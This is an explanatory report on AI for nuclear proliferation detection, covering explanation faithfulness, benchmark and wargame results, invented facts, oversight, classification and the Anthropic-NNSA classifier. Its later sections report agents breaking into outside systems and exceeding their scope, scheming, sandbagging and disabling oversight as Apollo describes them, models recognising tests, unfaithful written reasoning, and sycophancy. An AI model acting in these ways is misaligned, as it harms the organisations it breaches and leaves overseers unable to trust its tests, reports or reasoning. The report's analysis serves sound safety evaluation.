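Explainable AI is a set of methods for finding out why a system produced a particular output. NNSA's nonproliferation research office held an online workshop on it in September 2020, the first in a series on AI for proliferation detection, and more than 170 people attended. At the time, the office was also funding a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to work on explainable AI.

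In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), Mark Greaves, a researcher at the laboratory, contrasted the search for nuclear weapons programmes with Amazon's recommendations. Amazon has vast amounts of data, and wrongly suggesting a lawn mower does little harm. A system that estimates whether a state has a nuclear weapon has far less data, and a mistake would be far more serious. Greaves therefore wanted the system at least to explain its conclusions, so that people could check them and use their own expertise to make up for gaps in its training.

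Angela Sheffield, who managed the office's data science work, gave a related reason in an article by NNSA (2021). She said conventional models rely only on data, and that data in national security are noisy, sparse and not equally trustworthy. The second workshop therefore looked at ways to build existing knowledge, such as the physics of a signal, into a model. Explanations could then help a specialist check whether the model was using that knowledge.

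Marc Wonders, who helped organise the workshops, described further uses in PNNL's *Graduate Fellow Explores Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2021). Explanations could help developers choose between models, anticipate how a model might respond to a new situation, and find out whether a problem needed AI at all. He thought AI for proliferation detection often had to be explainable to be usable.

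In a familiar example, a classifier can seem to tell wolves from huskies when it is really detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. The same two animals appear in PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021). If an explanation highlights the snow, a person sees the mistake at once. A detector of enrichment plants that relied on the roof colour of known plants would have the same kind of fault.

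Explanations help human reviewers only if they are accurate. Suppose a model flags a trading company because its name resembles one in the training data. When an analyst asks for its reasons, the model cites the company's missing website and its order for high-strength steel. Both facts are true, and the analyst may find them persuasive, but neither led to the flag. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output. The analyst could test this one by deleting the steel order from the record and running the model again. If the company's score stayed the same, the order probably had not contributed to the flag.

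An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates how the model reached its conclusion, can still contain a useful lead. If it cites a company's steel order, for example, the order may deserve investigation regardless of how the model used it. But the explanation doesn't help the analyst predict how the model will assess the next company. The analyst needs a faithful explanation to judge the model, as well as evidence to judge its conclusion, and can easily mistake a persuasive explanation for both.

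### The "curtains" case

Anderson and colleagues report an example, from researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, of how people can misread an explanation. The researchers were working with spectrograms, pictures that show how strong a signal is at each frequency over time. They started from an image model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Developers often adapt such models to other kinds of image.

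To check whether a model had learned sensible features, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. Specialists knew that particular frequencies should matter in these signals, and these would appear in the maps mainly as vertical stripes. If a model's maps showed the stripes, it would seem to be classifying the signal for the right reasons.

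The original ImageNet model sometimes produced maps with the expected stripes. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that the model had classified those spectrograms as "curtains", one of its categories for everyday objects, presumably because the stripes resembled folds of cloth.

The saliency map may well have been faithful, because the striped regions probably did produce the answer. But a saliency map shows only where the influential parts of an image are, not what the model treats them as. The specialists filled in the rest of the explanation from their own knowledge, and in this case they got it wrong.

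The label "curtains" made the error obvious. Once developers adapt the model to spectrograms, it can only answer with types of signal, so no such label would appear even if the model still relied on patterns it had learned from cloth. Relying on those patterns might do no harm, since a feature that detects folds may also detect frequency bands, but the map could not show whether it was harmful.

A developer can guard against this by applying the same check to a model that was not trained on the subject. If that model also passes, as the ImageNet model sometimes did, a pass is weak evidence that any model has learned the right features. Anderson and colleagues still see some value in comparing explanations with experts' expectations, including after deployment, when a mismatch may show that new data no longer resemble the training data. They advise care when people may not be able to understand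 a prediction directly.

### The noise experiment

The Oak Ridge researchers also modified their model to make its outputs and explanations more stable. They used neural stochastic differential equations, which inject random noise into the network's calculations, and examined how much the importance of each part of the signal fluctuated. Parts that stayed important despite the noise deserved more confidence as explanations.

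Anderson and colleagues say that this approach can "greatly enhance" a model's robustness to noise. They base this on a comparison of accuracy at eight noise levels. The last column below restates the difference, assuming the test set contained 32 spectrograms.

| Noise level | Original model | Modified model | Extra correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.38% | 87.50% | 1 |
| 0.10 (printed as 0.01) | 71.88% | 75.00% | 1 |
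| 0.15 | 56.25% | 62.50% | 2 |
| 0.20 | 56.25% | 53.12% | −1 |
| 0.25 | 25.00% | 40.62% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 12.50% | 21.88% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.12% | 9.38% | 2 |
| 1.00 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0 |

The second noise level is probably a misprint, since it appears between 0.05 and 0.15. The modified model did better at six levels, tied at the highest, and did worse at 0.20, with 53.12 per cent against 56.25 per cent.

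Anderson and colleagues do not give the size of the test set, but every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/32 after rounding, so they probably tested each model on only 32 spectrograms. A set of 64 could give the same percentages only if the number of correct answers were even for all 16 scores, which is very unlikely.

If the inference is right, the results are much weaker evidence than the percentages make them look. The gap of more than 15 percentage points at noise level 0.25 amounts to five spectrograms. In the most favourable case, both models were tested on the same 32 spectrograms, and the modification corrected five errors and introduced none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The setback at 0.20 is a difference of one spectrogram, so it is not much evidence against the method either. Overall, the results lean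 towards the modified model, but if the researchers reused the same spectrograms at every noise level, the eight comparisons are not independent.

Two papers report the problem that the method addresses. *Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024), also from Oak Ridge, describes existing models of this type as brittle when their input is noisy. *Neural SDEs for Robust and Explainable Analysis of Electromagnetic Unintended Radiated Emissions* tests similar models on stray signals from electronic devices. Moderate noise reduced one model's F1-score, which combines misses and false alarms, to 0.008 out of 1. The paper also found that the models' explanations did not reflect the structure of the signals.

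The comparison of the two Oak Ridge models measures only their accuracy under noise, not whether their explanations are faithful. A model could keep giving the right answer in noisy conditions while its saliency map highlighted the wrong part of the signal.

### Language models' explanations and written reasoning

A language model can write fluent explanations of its answers, which makes it harder to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely persuasive. When an analyst asks why it gave an answer, the model generates new text that plausibly follows the question and answer, rather than looking up a record of its earlier calculations. ChatGPT received the maturity model's lowest transparency score partly for this reason.

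Many newer models, including the o-series that OpenAI installed at Los Alamos, write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because they affect the text that follows. If a model is calculating how much natural uranium a plant used, a reviewer can see whether it assumed 0.2 or 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. If the assumption is wrong, the reviewer can correct it and ask again.

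A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, because some of its calculations never appear as words. It may write a careful comparison of two explanations for a shipment after a detail in the prompt's wording has already biased it towards one. It may also write a step and then give an answer that does not depend on it. Even if a reviewer finds every written step reasonable, those steps may not be what determined the answer.

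Laboratories can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and they don't need a real secret weapons programme to do it. They could add a misleading clue to a set of documents, such as a note that a senior official already suspects a company, and compare the model's answers with and without it. When the clue changed the answer, they would count how often the written reasoning mentioned it. If it rarely did, the reasoning would be a poor account of how the model reached its answers.

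Test results would apply only to the model version tested. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A government laboratory that relied on reading an older model's reasoning could lose some of that protection by upgrading, even if the newer model answered more questions correctly. The laboratory would also find it harder to notice when a model was exceeding its instructions.

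Long explanations also take up the reviewer's time. An analyst who must read ten pages of reasoning for each of 50 findings may start to skim, and checking each step against the documents takes effort that people tend to avoid. Even for simpler models, it is unclear how much information users should see. Participants in the 2023 session that Anderson and colleagues describe asked whether people handling many cases could act on a full range of probabilities. They could not say whether to train users or redesign the systems, and Anderson and colleagues suggest the answer is probably some of both.

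### Whether testing can replace explanation

If explanations are so unreliable, it might be better to rely on testing alone. A test measures a system's error rate directly, whereas a saliency map gives only indirect evidence about it. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. According to PNNL's article on explainable AI, a system's decisions in low-stakes tasks can likewise be accurate enough to earn trust without anyone understanding them.

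Insisting on explanations can also reduce performance. Anderson and colleagues note this possible tradeoff and add that analysts may want to balance the two differently. If an explainable detector misses twice as many threats as an opaque one, an agency that insists on the explainable one is choosing to miss more threats. Testers can include the human reviewer in the trial, as the Sandia researchers did, and measure how well the person and the software do together.

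One argument for explanations is that the necessary tests are often impossible, because there are too few known weapons programmes to test on. A drug trial can enrol more patients, but developers of a detector can't find more programmes at will, and states can study the detector and change how they hide their work. A detector's past score is also a poor guide to how it will perform on a plant unlike any in its test set. In that case, it helps to know whether the detector relies on the heat from the plant or the colour of the roof.

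This is a good argument against relying on testing alone in such cases, but it does not make explanations any more accurate. Having too few real cases to test the detector properly also makes misleading explanations harder to notice. In the curtains case, the researchers could see that the model's answer was absurd, but with a suspected enrichment plant, nobody may know the right answer for years.

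Developers can at least test explanation methods on ordinary cases. They could build some detectors with a known flaw, such as a reliance on roof colour, and others without it. They would then ask analysts to pick out the flawed detectors, giving explanations to only half of the analysts. If the analysts with explanations did no better than the rest, an agency would have little reason to count those explanations as a safeguard. A good result would support using the method to look for similar flaws, though the method might miss a flaw the developers had not thought to plant.

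How much to rely on testing or explanation depends on the task. A site that can test its video software by staging intrusions has little need to know how the software recognises a person. A port can test its portals with real radioactive sources, and explanations might help its engineers find out why one source went undetected. Neither testing nor explanation is currently strong enough to support an accusation that a state has diverted plutonium. The safest approach there is for AI to point analysts to measurements, images and documents they can examine themselves, and for the analysts to drop any finding they cannot support without the model.

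## How general-purpose models behave in nuclear work

Analysts can check a model's factual claims against measurements and documents. But general-purpose models also recommend what to do, and analysts have no answer key for recommendations. Models with tools can also act on their own output. A model that does well on a nuclear science test might still give opposite advice to two officials who ask the same question, or open a database that its user had no permission to see. An agency therefore needs evidence of a model's behavior as well as its knowledge of the subject.

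### Reliability and governability

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, addressed its memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) to US defence and intelligence agencies. The memorandum starts from two principles in the government's existing frameworks, reliability and governability. Reliability means a model dependably does what its developers and users intend and avoids undesirable behaviour. Governability means people can keep the model under control, limit unintended consequences and disengage it if necessary.

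Suppose a model summarises inspection reports. It is reliable if it picks out the same important findings whenever an analyst gives it the same report. It is governable if it reads only the folder it is allowed to and stops when the analyst tells it to. A model with no tools can be very unreliable and still easy to govern, because it can only produce text.

Apollo Research's main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its abilities or aims. The memorandum recommends testing whether a model will disable its oversight, deliberately underperform, sabotage a task, lie about its actions or secretly use a restricted tool. It also recommends control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would contain the harm if these tests missed something.

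Apollo Research runs tests of this kind, so it has an interest in agencies requiring them. Still, the case for control evaluations does not depend on models having hidden goals, since a model that deletes a file by mistake does the same damage as one that deletes it on purpose. The memorandum gives no failure rates for any model.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, is the largest public test of how models advise on nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, and other experts reviewed them. In 76 escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chooses among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.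 The other 75 scenarios are divided equally among three decisions: whether to cooperate on arms control, how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons.

In one escalation scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The researchers put different real countries in the role of that state and added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving 380,560 responses.

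The benchmark has no correct answers and no human results for comparison. Its scores show how often a model chose each option, with every scenario counting equally.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use (escalation) | Nuclear use alone (escalation) | Same answer in all five runs (escalation) | Declined to cooperate (arms control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
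| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of escalation responses. A model that showed restraint in one domain did not reliably show it in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven. Every model most often chose the middle option on questions about intervening against another state's programme.

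All eight models rejected building nuclear weapons in about 99 per cent or more of their responses. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because every prompt in this domain included a sentence about officials' opinions, typically a concern that the plan would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The researchers did not test prompts without that sentence, so the size of its effect is unknown.

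The benchmark's most useful result for judging reliability is that models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Across all models, the five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts, and those prompts accounted for 78 per cent of its nuclear answers.

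A single run can easily miss behaviour that appears only some of the time. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a prompt, a tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Five independent runs would all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A consistent model can still have poor judgment. Of the models tested, Gemini was the most consistent in how it escalated, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

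The high refusal rates in the table for the other domains may partly reflect a test that offered only yes or no. When the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

The published worked example on intervention also appears to have its labels reversed. It lists a military operation as "no intervention" and taking no action as "high intervention". This may be only a misprint, but if the scoring used the same labels, it counted some answers at the wrong end of the scale.

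### Sensitivity to country, wording and language

How often models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of escalation responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55 and 13 per cent. Some of this variation may be appropriate because states have different doctrines. For example, models sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

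An earlier benchmark with the same lead author, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models were most likely to recommend threatening or using force when they advised the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest average rate of nuclear options. Both results could be right, since the tests used different models and questions, but the contrast shows that a single label such as "hawkish towards country X" would not describe a model's advice well.

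The nuclear benchmark tested the effect of wording by adding two sentences to otherwise identical escalation prompts. One said the situation threatened the state's survival, and the other raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, for instance by saying that some decision-makers favoured one. Nuclear options became significantly more common for three of the eight models, rising from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent for DeepSeek, from 12.8 to 17.0 per cent for GPT and from 20.9 to 25.0 per cent for GLM. Because the sentences always appeared together, the results do not show which of them mattered.

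The language of a prompt can greatly change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs.

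Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 37 per cent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 per cent when told to reason in English. The English rate had been 40 per cent without the instruction, so telling the model to write all its analysis in English more than doubled the number of launches, from 12 in 30 runs to 28 in 30.

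Japanese did not make every model more restrained, and five of the nine launched in most runs in every language. The experiment also used one stylised game, so it does not show how language affects the analysis of a real document. But proliferation analysts work with sources in many languages, and a laboratory that tests a model only in English would not know whether the model's conclusions change in other languages.

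### Simulated nuclear crises and their critics

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games and threatened strategic attack in 76 per cent. No model ever made concessions or withdrew.

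Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. In games without a deadline, it never went beyond the first level of nuclear use and lost every contest with another model. With one, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called it restrained.

The rules help explain these results. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so restraint tended to lose. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals for each model include these accidental escalations.

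Other games have produced much less escalation. In Payne's earlier experiment, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 decisions about international disputes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe their surprise when two nuclear-armed AI players avoided war, although the game included nuclear demonstrations as well as restraint. They then raised the stakes to see what would change. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to certain models under certain rules.

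Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce data about models, not about the human judgment that wargames study. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise says that abstract games reveal little about real escalation, and favours concrete scenarios informed by exercises with people. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because public writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, states exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is hard to know how models weigh such material.

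Some strategists want to use models to predict an adversary's reactions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes letting AI decide whether to strike, but imagines planners using a model that estimates a 2 per cent chance that a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base would provoke a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input. Peters argues that if models predict reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

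A model's forecasts of nuclear war are hard to verify. Checking a 2 per cent forecast requires hundreds of comparable crises, and no two states have ever fought a nuclear war. The benchmark results suggest asking for the same forecast many times and in several wordings as a modest first test. If the answer moves between 1 and 15 per cent, planners have no reason to rely on the 2 per cent figure, though a stable answer could still be wrong.

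### From policy advice to an analyst's tool

The benchmark tests how models advise a state, and its scenarios supply the facts. In one, an unstable regime has already acquired bomb materials on the black market, and the model only has to recommend a response. A proliferation analyst usually has to work out whether any such materials exist. A model's reluctance to recommend force is therefore not evidence that it would recognise a hidden enrichment plant, and a model that often recommends nuclear threats might still summarise trade records well.

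None of the eight models ran on a classified network with an agency's own files, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* recommends testing the whole configured system.

The methods carry over better than the numerical results. A laboratory could write 100 reports on industrial sites, half of them harmless, and ask a model how suspicious each site is. It could then repeat each question five times, vary the wording, and change only the country's name in the report. A country with a record of secret enrichment might reasonably get a higher score, since the base rate is higher there. But the analyst should know that the country's name contributed to the score, or they may count the same suspicion twice.

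When an analyst asks a model only to summarize a suspect site, the summary may also end with advice on what the government should do. The crisis studies provide some evidence that a stray phrase about urgency in the prompt could change that advice, so the simplest precaution is to instruct the model to leave out recommendations and check that it does.

### Invented facts and leading questions

Language models sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3, the model that Los Alamos named in its Venado announcement, had a hallucination rate of 33 per cent on a set of questions about public figures, against 16 per cent for the older o1. Because o3 made more claims overall, it also answered more of the questions correctly, 59 per cent against 47. A laboratory that compared only correct answers would have chosen o3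 without noticing that it invented more. The questions were about people, not nuclear facilities, and newer models may do better.

Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. That study concerned personal advice, and there seems to be no public measurement of sycophancy in proliferation analysis. The closest evidence comes from the nuclear benchmark's added sentences, which say that some officials favour a strike. But they also include a claim about national survival, so the effect of the officials' view can't be separated from the effect of that claim.

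Suppose an analyst suspects that a new industrial building contains a uranium enrichment plant. The file contains an electricity contract, a planning document that describes the building as a data centre, and satellite images of large cooling units and a new fence. The analyst asks, "Why do the cooling units and the fence show that this is an enrichment plant?"

The question assumes its answer, and the model might invent support for it, such as an inspection report that found traces of uranium. The analyst can catch this by looking for the report. Or the model might use only true facts, explaining that enrichment plants need cooling, power and security but leaving out that data centres need them too. Checking the citations would not reveal this omission, because they would all be correct.

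The analyst could instead ask the model which explanations fit the evidence, and what in the file counts for and against each. They could also reverse the question and ask why the evidence shows that the building is a data centre. If the model produces equally confident arguments for both conclusions, its argument for the first gives the analyst no reason to believe it.

Leading questions can make a model's warnings almost uninformative, even if the model detects slightly more enrichment plants. Suppose that with neutral questions a model calls 90 of 100 enrichment plants and 10 of 100 ordinary sites suspicious. With leading questions, it calls 95 of the plants and 60 of the ordinary sites suspicious. If 1 per cent of the sites an analyst examines are enrichment plants, a suspicious verdict raises the probability that a site is one to about 8 per cent after a neutral question, but only to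 about 1.6 per cent after a leading question.

Laboratories can measure these false alarms by testing models on ordinary buildings whose purpose is known. The tests should use real questions from working analysts, because people who already suspect something seldom ask about it neutrally. In 2002, a tool that readily supplied reasons for a user's theory would have made Iraq's aluminium tubes look even more like centrifuge parts.

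### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent, a model that can use tools to carry out a series of steps, can do harm directly, without a person first accepting its advice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

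OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). None of these cases involved nuclear work. The two break-ins happened during cyber evaluations, where agents are meant to attack something, so they do not show how often agents overstep during office tasks. But they show that capable agents from leading laboratories have gone beyond the systems they were supposed to touch, and that the laboratories' test arrangements did not stop them.

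An agency can't rely on instructions alone to keep an AI agent within bounds. Suppose an agent is compiling a report on a shipping company and lacks access to a customs database. While searching old files, it finds an administrator's password. Using the password would help complete the task, and a model that pursues the task persistently might do so without any hostile aim. On a classified network, such a model could put material from a restricted programme into a report for people who are not cleared to see it.

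Disconnecting the network from the internet would not prevent this, because the agent and the database are on the same network. Controls outside the model are more useful. The agent can have its own account with read-only access to named folders, software can block and record every other request, and a person can approve any step that sends or changes information. If the account cannot open the customs database, even with a password the agent finds, keeping the agent out no longer depends on how the model behaves.

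A control evaluation would test these barriers by assuming the model is trying to get past them. Testers could plant a realistic password in the files, instruct the model to get into the database by any means, and see whether the barriers hold and how quickly the staff notice. They should also practise stopping the agent halfway through a task, since switching it off may not stop other processes it has already started. Apollo Research recommends starting with unclassified information and few permissions, moving gradually to higher-stakes settings, and returning a model to controlled testing if it behaves worryingly. It also proposes setting acceptable failure rates in advance.

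These limits make an agent less useful. An agent that can read only three folders will miss connections to material in a fourth, and finding unexpected connections is much of the reason to use one. For threat reduction, though, it seems better to widen access one database at a time than to discover on a live network which limits the model doesn't follow.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing relies on the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption is weaker if the model can distinguish a test from real use. The clues may be simple, such as fictional country names, an unusually tidy set of files or a password left in plain sight. A model may behave differently in situations that look like tests simply because of its training, without any plan to deceive.

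Touchent's study gives a small example of models behaving differently depending on how real a request looks. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Neither result alone is enough to predict how a model would respond to an official in a real crisis.

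Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of trustworthiness if a model can recognise the test. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is faulty, meaning that it would exceed its authority in use. Suppose also that a sound model always passes the agency's test, while a faulty one that cannot recognise the test passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then reduces the agency's estimate from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if a faulty model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 81 per cent of the time, and a pass reduces the estimate only to about 8 per cent.

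More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the rest. A failed test is still informative, because a model that breaks its limits in what appears to be a test is unlikely to be safer in real use.

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that a model's awareness that it is being evaluated can undermine security assessments, and that evaluators need deeper access to the model's internal workings. Researchers could then look for signs that the model has classed a situation as a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The method is still inexact and depends on the supplier's permission.

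An agency can also make its tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. It could use real past assignments with the real filing system, including its duplicates and dead links, and hide occasional test cases in the daily workload after deployment. Ports can similarly check their radiation monitors with hidden radioactive sources. Unlike a radiation monitor, an AI agent might notice that it is being tested, so a laboratory would have to keep changing the hidden cases and compare the agent's behaviour on them with its logs from ordinary work.

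## Secrecy, tampering and outside suppliers

A laboratory that hides test cases among an AI agent's real assignments needs someone who knows what those assignments look like. It also needs someone who knows how the supplier built the model, to find out whether the model recognised the tests. In nuclear work, one person seldom knows both. An engineer at an AI company may know what went into the model's training data but lack the clearance to read the questions Los Alamos will give it. The company keeps the training data confidential, so a physicist at the laboratory who knows the right answers may have no access to it.

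Few people can examine the whole system, so mistakes and tampering are harder to find. The problem is worst in warhead verification, where two rival states must rely on the same device and neither can let the other see everything.

### Restricted Data and combined facts

Restricted Data is the main legal category of American nuclear secrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), it covers data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

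Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even a student working alone. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The regulations on Restricted Data are a little less automatic for private work, because only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing.

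Unclassified facts can also become classified when someone puts them together. One public document might name a factory and another might describe a weapon part. If neither reveals that the factory makes the part, a sentence that does could be classified. The regulatory term for this is classification by association. Classification by compilation applies to a large number of similar facts whose selection, arrangement or completeness makes the collection sensitive. A document classified this way has no markings on individual paragraphs, so a reader cannot tell which paragraphs are safe to repeat.

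Analysts want a language model largely to connect scattered facts. In 2024, an audience member asked the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force how it was dealing with models that might accidentally reveal secrets by combining unclassified data. The task force head remarked on how popular the question was, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

The rules for reviewing such outputs suit people who write a few reports a year. A trained human classifier can judge only subjects in which they have expertise, and must work from an approved guide or a marked source. If neither covers the case, the question goes to the Energy Department's Office of Classification, which has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report a new decision. Until then, staff must protect the document as at least Secret. If a laboratory asks a model 1,000 questions and 20 answers combine facts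 in ways no guide covers, the testers might have to lock up those 20 answers for months, even if every source was public.

In 1979, the government applied this principle to a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it using public information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued the magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop publication, arguing that the danger lay in setting out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson think that a model's answer assembled from public sources could count as Restricted Data for the same reason, and that the weights of a publicly released model might too, if users could retrieve the information from them. Both claims are predictions, and the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts.

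Grading a model's answers can also reveal secrets. If a cleared physicist tells an uncleared engineer that an answer about a weapon part is wrong, that helps the engineer narrow down the right one. A published table showing which kinds of shielding defeat a detector would help smugglers. Klein (2024) warns in *AI and Declassification* that adversaries could use language models to infer the redacted parts of released documents, and that documents released now must also withstand much more capable future models. He suggests that agencies try such attacks on documents before releasing them, but he opposes releasing dramatically less, because the public would lose trust. For a nuclear AI system, an agency could perhaps publish the number of test cases and a range for each error rate while keeping the test conditions secret.

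Once a laboratory trains a model on classified documents, the model may repeat parts of them to users without the right clearance, so the laboratory has to treat the weights as classified. If the model later behaves strangely, the laboratory cannot send it back to the supplier's engineers, who would normally be the best people to find the cause.

### The Anthropic and NNSA classifier

Anthropic and NNSA have the best-documented method for working across this barrier. In April 2024, NNSA's specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment to see whether it would help people make nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose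 the findings.

After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The staff could therefore build a defence without learning the secrets behind the list.

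They used the list to make a classifier that labels conversations with Claude as they happen, much as a spam filter labels emails. Testing it required conversations with known labels, but NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' data. Anthropic's staff therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

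The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic says this suggests that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. If all the errors were misses, the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that were misclassified were also the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that were missed, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of just over 300. Finding no false alarms in 80 cases is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.7 per cent, or 3,700 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic also does not say whether the reported figures come from new prompts or from ones its staff had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would probably make the figures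 too favourable.

The classifier raised some false alarms after Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic does not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed, and a careful proliferator may write less obvious ones.

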